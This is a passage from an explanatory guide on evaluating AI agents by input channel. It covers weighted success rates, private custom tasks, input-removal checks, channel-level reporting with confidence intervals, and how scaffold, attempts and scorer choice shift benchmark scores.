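| Voicemails and videos | 15% | OmniGAIA | Acting on the message in another program |

At the third step, the firm would test phones. With the rates in the first example, A's range narrows from 54–89% to 62–77%, and B's from 50.2–85.2% to 63.2–78.2%. The ranges still overlap, but B is now 1.2 points ahead on the tested parts combined. To overtake B overall, A would have to beat it by more than 8 points on audio and video (1.2 / 0.15).

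If no benchmark closely resembles its work, the firm can write its own tasks. Thirty or 40 voicemails with known correct outcomes would show whether an agent is usable, and would match the firm's work better than a public benchmark could. They would also be private, so no model could have seen the answers in training. The firm would need permission to use tenants' real voicemails, or staff could record similar ones.

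The fourth step can change the result a lot. If A passes nine of 30 tasks with recordings, and still passes six of those nine without them, the firm should replace those six in the audio and video set. These tasks may still be realistic, so the firm can keep them among the web or file tasks.

### Reporting results by channel

A report for agent A might look like this, if the firm ran 200 tasks in proportion to use:

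| Channel | Share of use | Passed | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Web | 40% | 68 of 80 | 85% | 76% to 91% |
| Files | 25% | 40 of 50 | 80% | 67% to 89% |
| Phone | 20% | 16 of 40 | 40% | 26% to 55% |
| Audio or video | 15% | 9 of 30 | 30% | 17% to 48% |
| **Weighted by use** | **100%** | | **66.5%** | **61% to 72%** |

A reader with a different mix can redo the calculation from the counts. The last interval is calculated as if the shares of use were exact, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger. If the firm had not tested phones, that row should read "not tested", because a blank or a dash could be mistaken for a zero, and leaving the row out would hide the gap.

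A report of benchmark scores should name the scaffold and the versions of the model and benchmark. On CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published research, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold. Princeton University reports that this was far higher than the same model's score in the benchmark's usual scaffold. After people corrected grading errors, the score rose to 95.5%, and the Princeton team declared the benchmark solved.

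Huang's analysis shows how much several other settings can matter:

- **Attempts.** On τ²-bench, the text version of the customer-service tasks, counting a success in any of four attempts raised scores by 17.7 to 20.4 points compared with a single attempt.
- **Run settings.** On that benchmark's telecom tasks, one model, o4-mini, scored anywhere from 42.1% to 98.9% across four published settings.
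- **The scorer.** On AgentRewardBench, experts' marks put Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, while GPT-4o-mini's marks put GPT-4o first.

A report should also describe any conversion of the input, including which software transcribed the voicemails, and give the results of the input-removal tests.

The results by channel can support a firmer conclusion than the total. With 200 tasks per agent and the rates in the first example, B's overall lead of 5.7 points has a margin of error of about 8 points, and the firm would need roughly 430 tasks per agent to confirm it. But B leads by 25 points on phones, with a margin of about 21, and by 30 points on audio and video, with a margin of about 24. The firm could therefore say with confidence that A is much worse on these channels, which together make up a third of the firm's work, though not yet that B is better overall.
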